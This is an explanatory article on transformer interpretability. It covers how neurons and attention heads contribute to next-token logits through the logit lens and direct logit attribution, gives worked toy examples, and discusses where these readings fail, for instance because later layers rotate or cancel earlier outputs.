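# Reading what a transformer's components promote: the logit lens, trained probes and models built to be readable

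## How a component changes the next-token prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version computes each prediction with nearly 37,000 neurons and 144 attention heads, and current models use far more. No engineer assigned these parts their functions, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour, try to work out what they do. One basic question is which next tokens a single part makes more or less likely.

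The question is tractable because a transformer combines the outputs of its parts by addition.

### One position, from embedding to probabilities

An embedding table converts the last token of an input into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the network.

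The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the residual stream. Each computes something from a normalised copy of the current vector and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion into a single sum:

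$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\text{Attn}_l + \text{FFN}_l\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $\text{Attn}_l$ and $\text{FFN}_l$ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer $l$. The sum describes how the outputs combine. It leaves open how each one came about, and a block in layer 10 computes its output from everything that layers 1 to 9 have added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The paper also points out that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give the same model.

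Three operations turn the final vector into probabilities. Layer normalisation subtracts the average entry from every entry, divides by a measure of their spread and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. The next-token prediction uses only the last position's final vector, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and so only the last can draw on the whole input.

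### Neurons

A feed-forward block multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix, applies a simple curve to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by another matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the same computation as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \sum_u a_u\, c_u, \qquad a_u = \phi(w_u \cdot z)$$

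The vector $w_u$ is the neuron's input direction, and its dot product with $z$ is large when $z$ points the same way. The function $\phi$ is an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a similar but smooth function that can output small negative values. Its output is a single number, the activation $a_u$, which scales the write vector $c_u$. Geva and colleagues call $c_u$ a value vector, and other papers call it a write column. Training fixes $w_u$ and $c_u$, so only $a_u$ varies between inputs, and the neuron can move the residual stream only along the line of $c_u$.

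Many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated neurons, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A gated neuron has two input directions. The network takes the dot product of the input with each, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. The activation can therefore be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron adds the reverse of its write vector and raises the logits of tokens that the vector itself would lower, so an interpretation that ignores the sign will get the neuron's effect backwards.

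### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads that run side by side. Textbooks usually say that the block joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so each head also contributes separately.

An attention head performs two almost independent computations. The first determines how much the head attends to each position. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position the head may attend to, then takes their dot products and turns them into weights that sum to one. The second determines what information the head moves. It converts the residual vector at each source position into a shorter value vector (64 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), averages these vectors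 using the weights, and expands the average to full width with the head's output matrix. Elhage and colleagues suggest showing this separation by running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

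The split between where a head attends and what it moves constrains what the head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer, attention-only model raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it moves depends only on "keep". It therefore also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues call such side effects bugs.

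Each of the 64 numbers in the averaged vector is a channel, and each multiplies its own fixed column of the output matrix. A channel therefore has the same form as a neuron, a number times a write vector, so *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts the two in the same way. The word "component" covers a neuron, a channel or a whole head. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes that neuron's axis, but a channel's axis is arbitrary. One could mix a head's 64 channels by a rotation and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the model's behaviour.

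### From a write vector to a logit

The final vector is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, so each component's share of a logit should be easy to compute. Normalisation is the only obstacle, and Elhage and colleagues show that most of it is harmless: subtracting the average and multiplying by the gain are fixed linear operations. The division by the spread does depend on the input, but it applies one number to the entire vector, and after a run that number is known. Oskin's formula for the amount that component $u$ contributes to the logit of token $t$ is

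$$\kappa_{u,t} = \frac{a_u}{\rho}\; c_u \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the scale of the final vector, $\gamma$ is the learned gain, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $U_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding and $\bar U$ is the average row. Researchers call this kind of split direct logit attribution. The amounts for all components add up exactly to their combined contribution to the logit, and the embeddings also contribute. The split is exact only for the run as it happened, because every component helps to set $\rho$, so deleting one would also rescale the contributions of all the others.

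The formula subtracts the average row because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A component therefore changes the prediction only by raising some tokens' logits relative to others. Promoting a token means raising its logit in this relative sense, and suppressing it means lowering it. A made-up example with a three-word vocabulary shows why the comparison matters. It omits normalisation and uses a neuron with an activation of 2, whose write vector has dot products of 0.5, 1 and −0.5 with the three unembedding rows.

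| Token | Logit before | Neuron adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | +1 | 3 | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| coffee | 1 | +2 | 3 | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| car | 0 | −1 | −1 | 9.0% | 0.9% |

The neuron raises the logit of "tea", even relative to the average of the three, but "tea" loses probability because the logit of "coffee" rises more. A positive score multiplies a token's weight by a factor greater than one, but softmax then divides by the total weight, which also changes. Geva and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they describe a positive score as increasing a token's probability. Their division of the score into two factors is still useful. The dot product of the write vector and the unembedding row is a static score, the same for every input, and the activation is a dynamic coefficient that scales all the neuron's static scores together.

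### Four questions about one component

Readers can easily confuse what a component responds to, what it writes, which tokens that output directly raises, and what effect the output has after later layers have used it.

What a neuron responds to depends on its input direction, or on both input directions if it is gated. The common way to find out is to collect passages that strongly activate the neuron and look for what they share. This shows what the neuron detects, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how the neuron affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have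 little in common apart from the answer, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

The neuron writes its activation times its write vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and thousands in larger models. Naming the vector means asking whether it corresponds to recognisable tokens. This is narrower than asking what the neuron writes, because a vector can carry content that no vocabulary token expresses, such as a grammatical marker that some later layer needs.

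Multiplying a component's write by the unembedding, with the normalisation above, gives its direct effect on the token logits. For a neuron in the last feed-forward block, this is the whole effect on the logits, apart from the neuron's influence on $\rho$. For a neuron halfway up, the direct effect covers only what its write contributes by reaching the unembedding unchanged. Later heads and neurons also take that write as input, and it affects what they write.

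A component's effect on the prediction can come entirely from how later components respond to what it writes. Elhage and colleagues describe a pair of heads that continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage and "Harry" comes up again. A head in an early layer has already copied into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Potter" holds information about "Harry". At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter". What the early head wrote at "Potter" contributes nothing directly to the prediction, because the direct contributions come only from what components write at the second "Harry". Yet the later head needs that information to attend to the right position. Multiplying write vectors by the unembedding cannot reveal this indirect role. Researchers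 have to trace the connections between components, or remove the component and run the model again.

### Why components come without meanings

Training adjusts all the weights only to make the observed next token more probable. It does not penalize a neuron for serving two unrelated purposes if the predictions are right. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the hidden units of a conventional feed-forward layer "have no reason to be individually meaningful".

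The superposition hypothesis offers a more specific reason to expect mixed neurons. It holds that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some concept. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can use those if it tolerates some interference. In the simplest case, three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a unit tuned to either of the others gets an input of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so no error results. When two are active together, each of their units gets 0.5 instead of 1. If features are rare, two are rarely active together, so the network can represent the third feature with little added error. However, the network becomes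 harder to interpret, because each of the plane's two axes now responds to more than one feature. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts in this way.

Many neurons also have to share the residual stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

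Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He attributes the polysemantic neurons of an early image model, which provided much of the original evidence for superposition, to faults in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. The dispute affects how hopeful one should be about finding a single meaning for a neuron, but researchers still have to examine an ordinary trained model to learn what its neurons mean.

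Post-hoc reading interprets a trained model with a method that played no part in its training. The logit lens, for example, multiplies a neuron's write vector by the unembedding and lists the highest-scoring tokens. One can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a chosen label from the model's activations. Built-in readability comes from the design, which gives some internal quantity a stated meaning from the start. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, some units take two numbers $A$ and $B$ between 0 and 1 and compute $A \times (1 - B)$, so a high value means "A present, B absent".

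## Reading a component through the output matrix

The unembedding matrix turns a model's final residual vector into one logit per vocabulary token. The same multiplication works on any vector of the same length, including every intermediate state, component output and write vector. The logit lens consists of multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix and looking at which tokens score highest and lowest. It needs no training or labelled examples, and for a write vector, no input text.

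### The procedure

1. Choose what to read. The whole residual stream after some layer gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A component's output on one input gives what that component adds directly on that input. A write vector alone gives what a neuron adds whenever it is active, up to a multiplier.
2. Apply the final normalisation. A whole state can go through it like any final vector. For a component's output, subtract the average entry, multiply by the learned gain, and divide by the scale of the model's actual final vector on that run. A write vector on its own has no run and therefore no scale, but dividing every score by the same positive number would not change their order anyway.
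3. Multiply by the unembedding to get one score per token. Subtract the average score, because only differences between logits affect the prediction.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom.
5. For a write vector, multiply the scores by the neuron's activation on the input of interest, and keep the sign. A negative activation swaps the two ends.

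A made-up model with four tokens, a two-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation shows the arithmetic. Its unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "dog", (1.5, 0.5) for "cat", (0, 2) for "run" and (−1, −1) for "the". The residual stream holds (0, 1), and a neuron with the write vector (1, −0.5) has an activation of 2.

| Token | Logit before | Score of the write vector | Score × activation | Logit after |
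|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | +4 | 4 |
| cat | 0.5 | 1.25 | +2.5 | 3 |
| run | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| the | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

The top token changes from "run" to "dog", whose probability rises from about 10% to 72%. The write vector alone shows that the neuron promotes "dog" most and "run" least, but not whether it changes the prediction, which also depends on the activation and on what the residual stream already holds. With an activation of 0.5, "run" would still come first. At −2, the neuron would raise the logit for "run" to 4 and lower the logit for "dog" to −4.

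### A fixed score and a changing coefficient

The write vector's scores in the table are the neuron's static scores, and the activation of 2 is its dynamic coefficient. Geva and colleagues derive this split for any neuron. Suppose the residual stream holds $x$ and a neuron adds $a_u c_u$, its activation times its write vector. If one reads a prediction immediately afterwards, again without normalisation, the probability of token $t$ is

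$$p(t \mid x + a_u c_u) = \frac{\exp(U_t \cdot x + a_u\, U_t \cdot c_u)}{Z} \;\propto\; \exp(U_t \cdot x)\,\cdot\,\exp(a_u\, U_t \cdot c_u)$$

where $U_t$ is the token's unembedding row and $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. The factor $\exp(U_t \cdot x)$ is the weight the token had already, and the neuron multiplies it by $\exp(a_u\, U_t \cdot c_u)$. In the example the multiplier is about 55 for "dog" and 0.14 for "run". Its exponent is the static score $U_t \cdot c_u$ times the dynamic coefficient $a_u$, so one needs to rank the vocabulary only once per neuron. Each input then stretches the ranking, shrinks it or turns it upside down.

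Reversals happen even in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes far below zero. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative coefficients are sometimes among the ten that contribute most to a layer's output. Gated neurons can have strong activations of either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both such a neuron's write vector and the input direction that bypasses the activation function leaves its behaviour exactly the same. Which end of a gated neuron's token list comes out on top is therefore arbitrary. Until one has looked at the activations, the bottom of the list is as likely as the top to show the neuron's usual effect.

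### Direct logit attribution with normalisation

Direct logit attribution does the same calculation for every component on a single input. In the example, the earlier state contributes 0 to the final "dog" logit of 4, and the neuron contributes 4. A real model's logit has thousands of such terms, and sorting them shows which components contributed most to a token's logit, or to the difference between two tokens' logits.

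Real models also normalise the final vector, and researchers usually handle this by treating the spread recorded during the run as a constant. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the average, so models that use it don't need that part of step 2. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that the same method works for the normalisation before each attention or feed-forward block, so one can also split up a middle layer's input.

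A component's share of a logit can differ from the effect of removing it, because removing it also changes the scale. Suppose the four-token model divides its final vector, (2, 0), by the vector's length, 2. The neuron's share of the logit for "run" is then −2 ÷ 2 = −1. Without the neuron, the vector would be (0, 1), with length 1, and the logit for "run" would be 2 instead of 0. The neuron therefore lowers the logit by 2, twice what the attribution gives.

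The gap can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the attribution for the correct next token with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They computed the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, normalising again and taking the difference in that token's logit. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The comparison uses raw logits, so part of the gap may be a shift common to all tokens, which does not affect the softmax probabilities.

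They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to use fixed divisors instead of input-dependent ones, and the error fell to zero, as the algebra requires. After the change, models of all four GPT-2 sizes made only slightly worse predictions on most text, though they became overconfident. This makes exact attribution possible, but for a slightly different model from the one a researcher may have set out to study.

The error may matter less for finding out which tokens a neuron promotes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 completes phrases such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. It compares logit-lens readings of three important neurons with their direct effects, measured by changing each neuron's output only along its direct path to the logits. For each neuron, and for the sum of ten neurons, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern across tokens but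 different magnitudes. The evidence covers only a few neurons in one layer on one task. It does not conflict with the 49% figure, because a single neuron usually changes the final vector's scale less than a whole head does.

Some neurons affect the prediction almost entirely through the scale, so ranking neurons by their logit shares alone will miss them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found one in the last layer of a model with GPT-2 medium's architecture. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but its token scores varied less than those of any other neuron, so its logit-lens list is close to meaningless. When they increased its activation, the scale of the final vector rose sharply, all the logits moved closer together, and the model became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Baroni and colleagues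 provide a check on this explanation. They replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, which changed the loss of the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version with fixed divisors.

### From whole states to single write vectors

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. The post applies it to whole states in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave tokens of a plausible kind, then increasingly good guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was at one stage "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". Other predictions appeared only at the end. When a passage repeated the words "when people say plasma", the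 model settled on the second "plasma" only in its last few layers.

As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vector at every layer and still compute the same predictions, and applying the unembedding to the intermediate states would then give meaningless results. The post gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the coordinate system stays the same by default. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

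By this argument, the states should resemble the input token at first and gradually come to resemble the output. In GPT-2, the readings stopped looking like the input almost immediately after the first layer, which nostalgebraist found puzzling. He noted in an addendum that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high among 50,257 tokens, which makes the result less puzzling. The argument describes a tendency, so a middle layer's frame can still differ from the unembedding's.

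In 2022, Geva and colleagues applied the method to single write vectors instead of whole states and tested whether people could recognise patterns in the results. They used the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and drew 10 write vectors at random from each layer, which gave 120 for GPT-2 and 160 for WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. A pattern counted only if at least four tokens shared it. The students marked which tokens belonged to each pattern and classified it as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs, with a separate class for names in WikiLM. They also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread, and the outputs of whole feed-forward layers.

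| What the annotators read | Tokens matched, GPT-2 | Tokens matched, WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single write vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Single write vectors, leaving out stopwords and punctuation | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Whole-layer outputs, leaving out stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Some lists were very clear, such as one GPT-2 vector's, which included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". The random vectors are the more important comparison because they show how easily people find four related words among 30. GPT-2's write vectors were 21 percentage points above that baseline. The contrast is sharper for semantic patterns, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for write vectors and 4% for random ones.

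In GPT-2, whole-layer outputs scored lower on readability than single write vectors when stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") were excluded, but higher when they were included. Excluding them is reasonable when looking for concepts, since one learns little about what a layer contributed from a list of function words and commas. But the choice reverses the result, so this comparison supports splitting a layer into neurons less strongly than the comparison with random vectors supports reading neurons at all.

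The annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, and Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed patterns among rare words and word fragments. If so, the percentages are too low. But nobody had to use a label to predict what a neuron would do on new text, so the study measures how recognisable the lists are and does not test how well the labels describe the neurons' effects. Both models are also old and small, and neither has gated neurons.

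The annotators' lists were computed without the final normalisation. To see whether this mattered in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens with and without it for every write vector. On average, about 23 of the 30 tokens were the same, an overlap of 64.5% when shared tokens are counted as a fraction of all the distinct tokens in both lists. Leaving out the normalisation will usually preserve a list's general theme, but a claim about one particular token may not hold.

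### Neurons that suppress tokens

In the same study, Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. They examined the ten neurons that contributed most in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 Wikipedia examples. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3, and the strongest of them gave it 8.5. When the leading token fell behind, its average score was only 0.1, so it had mostly lost its place because other tokens overtook it. In the last two layers, however, some neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score.

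Gurnee and colleagues examined this more systematically by multiplying every neuron's write vector by the unembedding and describing the shape of the resulting scores. They used five models with the GPT-2 medium architecture that differed only in their random starting weights. A prediction neuron gives high scores to a few related tokens and scores near zero to nearly everything else. One such neuron raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly occur as years. A suppression neuron gives strongly negative scores to a few related tokens and scores near zero to nearly everything else. One of these lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that do not. Kurtosis and skew can be used to identify the first two types automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few scores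 lie far from the rest, and skew shows whether those scores are high or low. Partition neurons can be identified by the high variance of their scores.

In all five models, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onward, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common just before the end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same result. They therefore amended the earlier conclusion to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress.

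Suppression neurons also show why one should look at a neuron's output as well as its input. Those that lower the logits of year tokens are far more active when the next token is a year, so a researcher who looked only at when they activate would probably assume that they help to predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they correct for other neurons that raise those logits too much. That explanation is a conjecture, but the weights and the sign of the activation determine the direction of the effect.

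The clearest examples come from a selected group of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different starting weights, and only 1–5% qualified. Nearly all of the qualifying neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. The lists for other neurons are probably less tidy.

### Attention heads

One can read an attention head's output on a particular input, or its weights. Reading the output has worked well for heads that copy words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a well-known case in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The outputs of some heads, known as name movers, decode to the correct name, while the outputs of others, the negative name movers, lower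 that name's logit.

Reading the weights is harder because a head has no single write vector. The product of its value and output matrices converts what the head reads at the attended positions into what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying a token's embedding by this product and then by the unembedding shows which tokens the head would promote after attending to that token. This is realistic only for heads in early layers, since later heads receive vectors that have changed a great deal from the original embeddings.

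Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the combined matrix into parts with singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple ones. A head's output is then

$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\bar z \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

where $\bar z$ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors at the source positions, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed directions and $\sigma_k$ is a fixed size. In GPT-2 small the sum has 64 terms, or 65 with the bias. Each term has the same form as a neuron's contribution, a number that depends on the input times a fixed write vector $v_k$, so one can rank the vocabulary once for each. A head's individual channels are a poor choice for this purpose, since one can rotate them without changing the model. That rotation cancels out in the combined matrix and leaves its singular directions as they were. Only their signs remain arbitrary,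 as they are for gated neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues tried this on sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 should complete with "he". Several directions had token lists that were easy to interpret. In layer 10, head 9 (counting from zero), the largest direction promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Its coefficient averaged +0.652 when the sentence was about a woman and −0.273 when it was about a man. A direction in layer 9, head 7 promotes "his" and "he", with averages of +0.115 for men and −0.453 for women. This direction therefore lowers masculine pronouns in sentences about women more than it raises them in sentences about men, which can't be inferred from the token list alone.

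One direction in layer 11, head 7 has by far the largest $\sigma_k$ of those listed, and its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". But its coefficient averaged 0.755 for men and 0.774 for women, so it promotes feminine pronouns by almost the same amount in both cases and does little to distinguish them. The token list accurately describes what the direction promotes, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction to choose a pronoun.

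Singular directions must also be perpendicular to one another, but training does not require a head's functions to be. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect each direction to match a meaningful function. They tested only GPT-2 small.

### Why a conventional model predicts "worst"

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) applies the full method to one prediction by a conventional 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, which the paper compares with a model built from named logical operations. The conventional model continues the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", and Oskin splits the logit of "worst" among the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of all 12 layers.

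The vectors that the feed-forward layers write decode into recognisable groups of words. One in layer 10, which Oskin labels "superlative", promotes "best", "worst" and "first", with "worst" second. Another in layer 11 promotes negative words such as "hell", "dead" and "crime". Their sum favours a word that is both superlative and negative, such as "worst".

The attention heads promote tokens with no evident connection. "Worst" comes below rank 44,000 in their lists, in the bottom eighth of the 50,257-token vocabulary, so if anything these heads push it down relative to most other tokens. Oskin concludes that what attention heads move is opaque to this kind of reading. That is too broad as a general rule, given the name movers and the pronoun directions in GPT-2 small. The conclusion is also based on a single prompt, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which web text quotes so often that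 the model may have memorised it.

The heads may still have been important here, even if their token lists are meaningless. The model makes its prediction at the final "the", and a feed-forward block can use only the residual vector at its own position, so any information about "best of times" must have reached that position through attention. Direct logit attribution attributes "worst" to the feed-forward blocks that wrote it, and doesn't count the heads' role in supplying the information those blocks used.

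## Where the direct reading goes wrong

The logit lens treats a component's output as if it went straight to the unembedding. Most of its errors come from ignoring what later layers and the final normalisation do to that output first, and the rest come from how people interpret the resulting list of tokens. A component can be important even if its list contains unrelated tokens, as with the attention heads in the "worst" example, and a list of related tokens does not show that the component promotes them in practice.

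### Later layers can change the frame

The four-token model had no layers above its neuron, so the neuron's write vector reached the unembedding unchanged. Now suppose that later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, sending $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. Layers can only add to the residual stream, but they can still produce this rotation by adding $(-x-y,\; x-y)$ when the stream holds $(x, y)$. The write vector (1, −0.5) then arrives at the unembedding as (0.5, 1).

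| Token | Direct score of (1, −0.5) | Score after the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| run | −1 | 2 |
| the | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In this model the neuron promotes "run" most, although the direct reading ranks "dog" first and "run" last. With an activation of 2, as before, the neuron changes the final vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 2), which raises the probability of "run" from about 25% to 93%.

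Direct logit attribution is still arithmetically correct here. The neuron directly adds 4 to the logit of "dog" and subtracts 2 from the logit of "run". Its write also changes the later layers' output, which subtracts 2 from the logit of "dog" and adds 6 to the logit of "run". The attribution lists that change under the later layers, although it would not have happened without the neuron.

Models differ in how far their middle layers depart from the unembedding's frame, and the logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a passage from the abstract of the original transformer paper, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with an extended version of the lens that first runs each state through the model's last layer. In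 BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens cannot read the earlier states in these models, so a reader might wrongly conclude that they do not start predicting until late.

Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons the logit lens goes wrong. It leaves out everything the remaining layers would add, but those additions may not average to zero, and the model may rely on their average as a constant. The directions in which hidden states vary also drift from layer to layer, and they often change sharply at the final layer. Their tuned lens fits a correction for both.

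In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin measured how much of a write survives in its original direction. Oskin added a small vector to the residual stream before a chosen layer of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design, then took the cosine between that vector and the resulting change at the top of the network. A cosine of 1 means the change points in the same direction as the vector, and in the four-token example the cosine is 0. It was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 (counting from zero) and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector, for those added just before the last layer. The original vector stays in the stream, but after an early write the later layers' responses outweigh it.

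Using the wrong frame can also hide a real connection between two components. Oskin compared what mid-network components write with what the later components using those writes respond to. When the write was put through the unembedding and the later component was described in its own layer's frame, the correlation was −0.02. When both were in the later component's frame, it was +0.28 and beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. The correlation is modest even in the right frame, but a researcher who saw only the first result would have reported no connection.

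The same problem is worse for input directions. Oskin tried to predict from a neuron's weights which eight tokens activate it most. Multiplying the neuron's input direction by the unembedding identified 7% of these tokens, compared with 1.6% by chance. Comparing the input direction with the average state that each token produces at the neuron's layer identified about 59%.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model's intermediate states will stay readable. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, test this in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, process one token per patch and usually classify the image from an extra "class" token. Researchers often apply the model's output layer to the patch tokens too, expecting the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant". Schaffer and colleagues measured how often an object's patches scored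 higher on average than the background. The rate was above 90% of images in most of the classifiers but below 15% in four, although those four also classified images accurately. It was 92.2% for DeiT-B/16 and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, which are two sizes of the same design. It was below 23% for all the models that match images with captions, such as CLIP.

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that good performance does not require readable states. They construct a one-layer transformer whose weights depend on a number $\alpha$. Every positive $\alpha$, and every $\alpha$ of −1 or less, produces exactly the same logits, which are optimal for the task. On average, the object scores above the background when $\alpha$ is positive and below it when $\alpha$ is −1 or less, and the difference disappears as $\alpha$ grows in either direction. A training method that uses only the logits therefore cannot distinguish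 these versions. In their experiments on synthetic images, changing the random seed sometimes produced an inverted model instead of a readable one.

The inversion rates may not carry over to language models, because a language model's unembedding is applied at every position, while most image classifiers train their output layer only on the class token. The proof's reasoning carries over and is consistent with nostalgebraist's point about rotated states. Readability therefore needs checking in each model, and a quick check is to apply the logit lens to whole states at the component's layer, on ordinary text. If they decode to nonsense or to the input token, there is little reason to trust a token list for a component at that depth. Sensible whole-state readings are only weak evidence that the list is reliable, because a few components may write in the unembedding's frame while their neighbours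 do not.

### Later components can cancel a write

In the rotated model, the later layers took back half of what the neuron had added to the logit of "dog". Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a trained model in which later heads remove nearly all of an earlier head's output. The model has four layers with eight heads each. To track how much of the head's output $b$ remains in a later state $a$, they used a projection ratio:

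$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input the six heads copy from, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the early head, not writing the opposite by coincidence.

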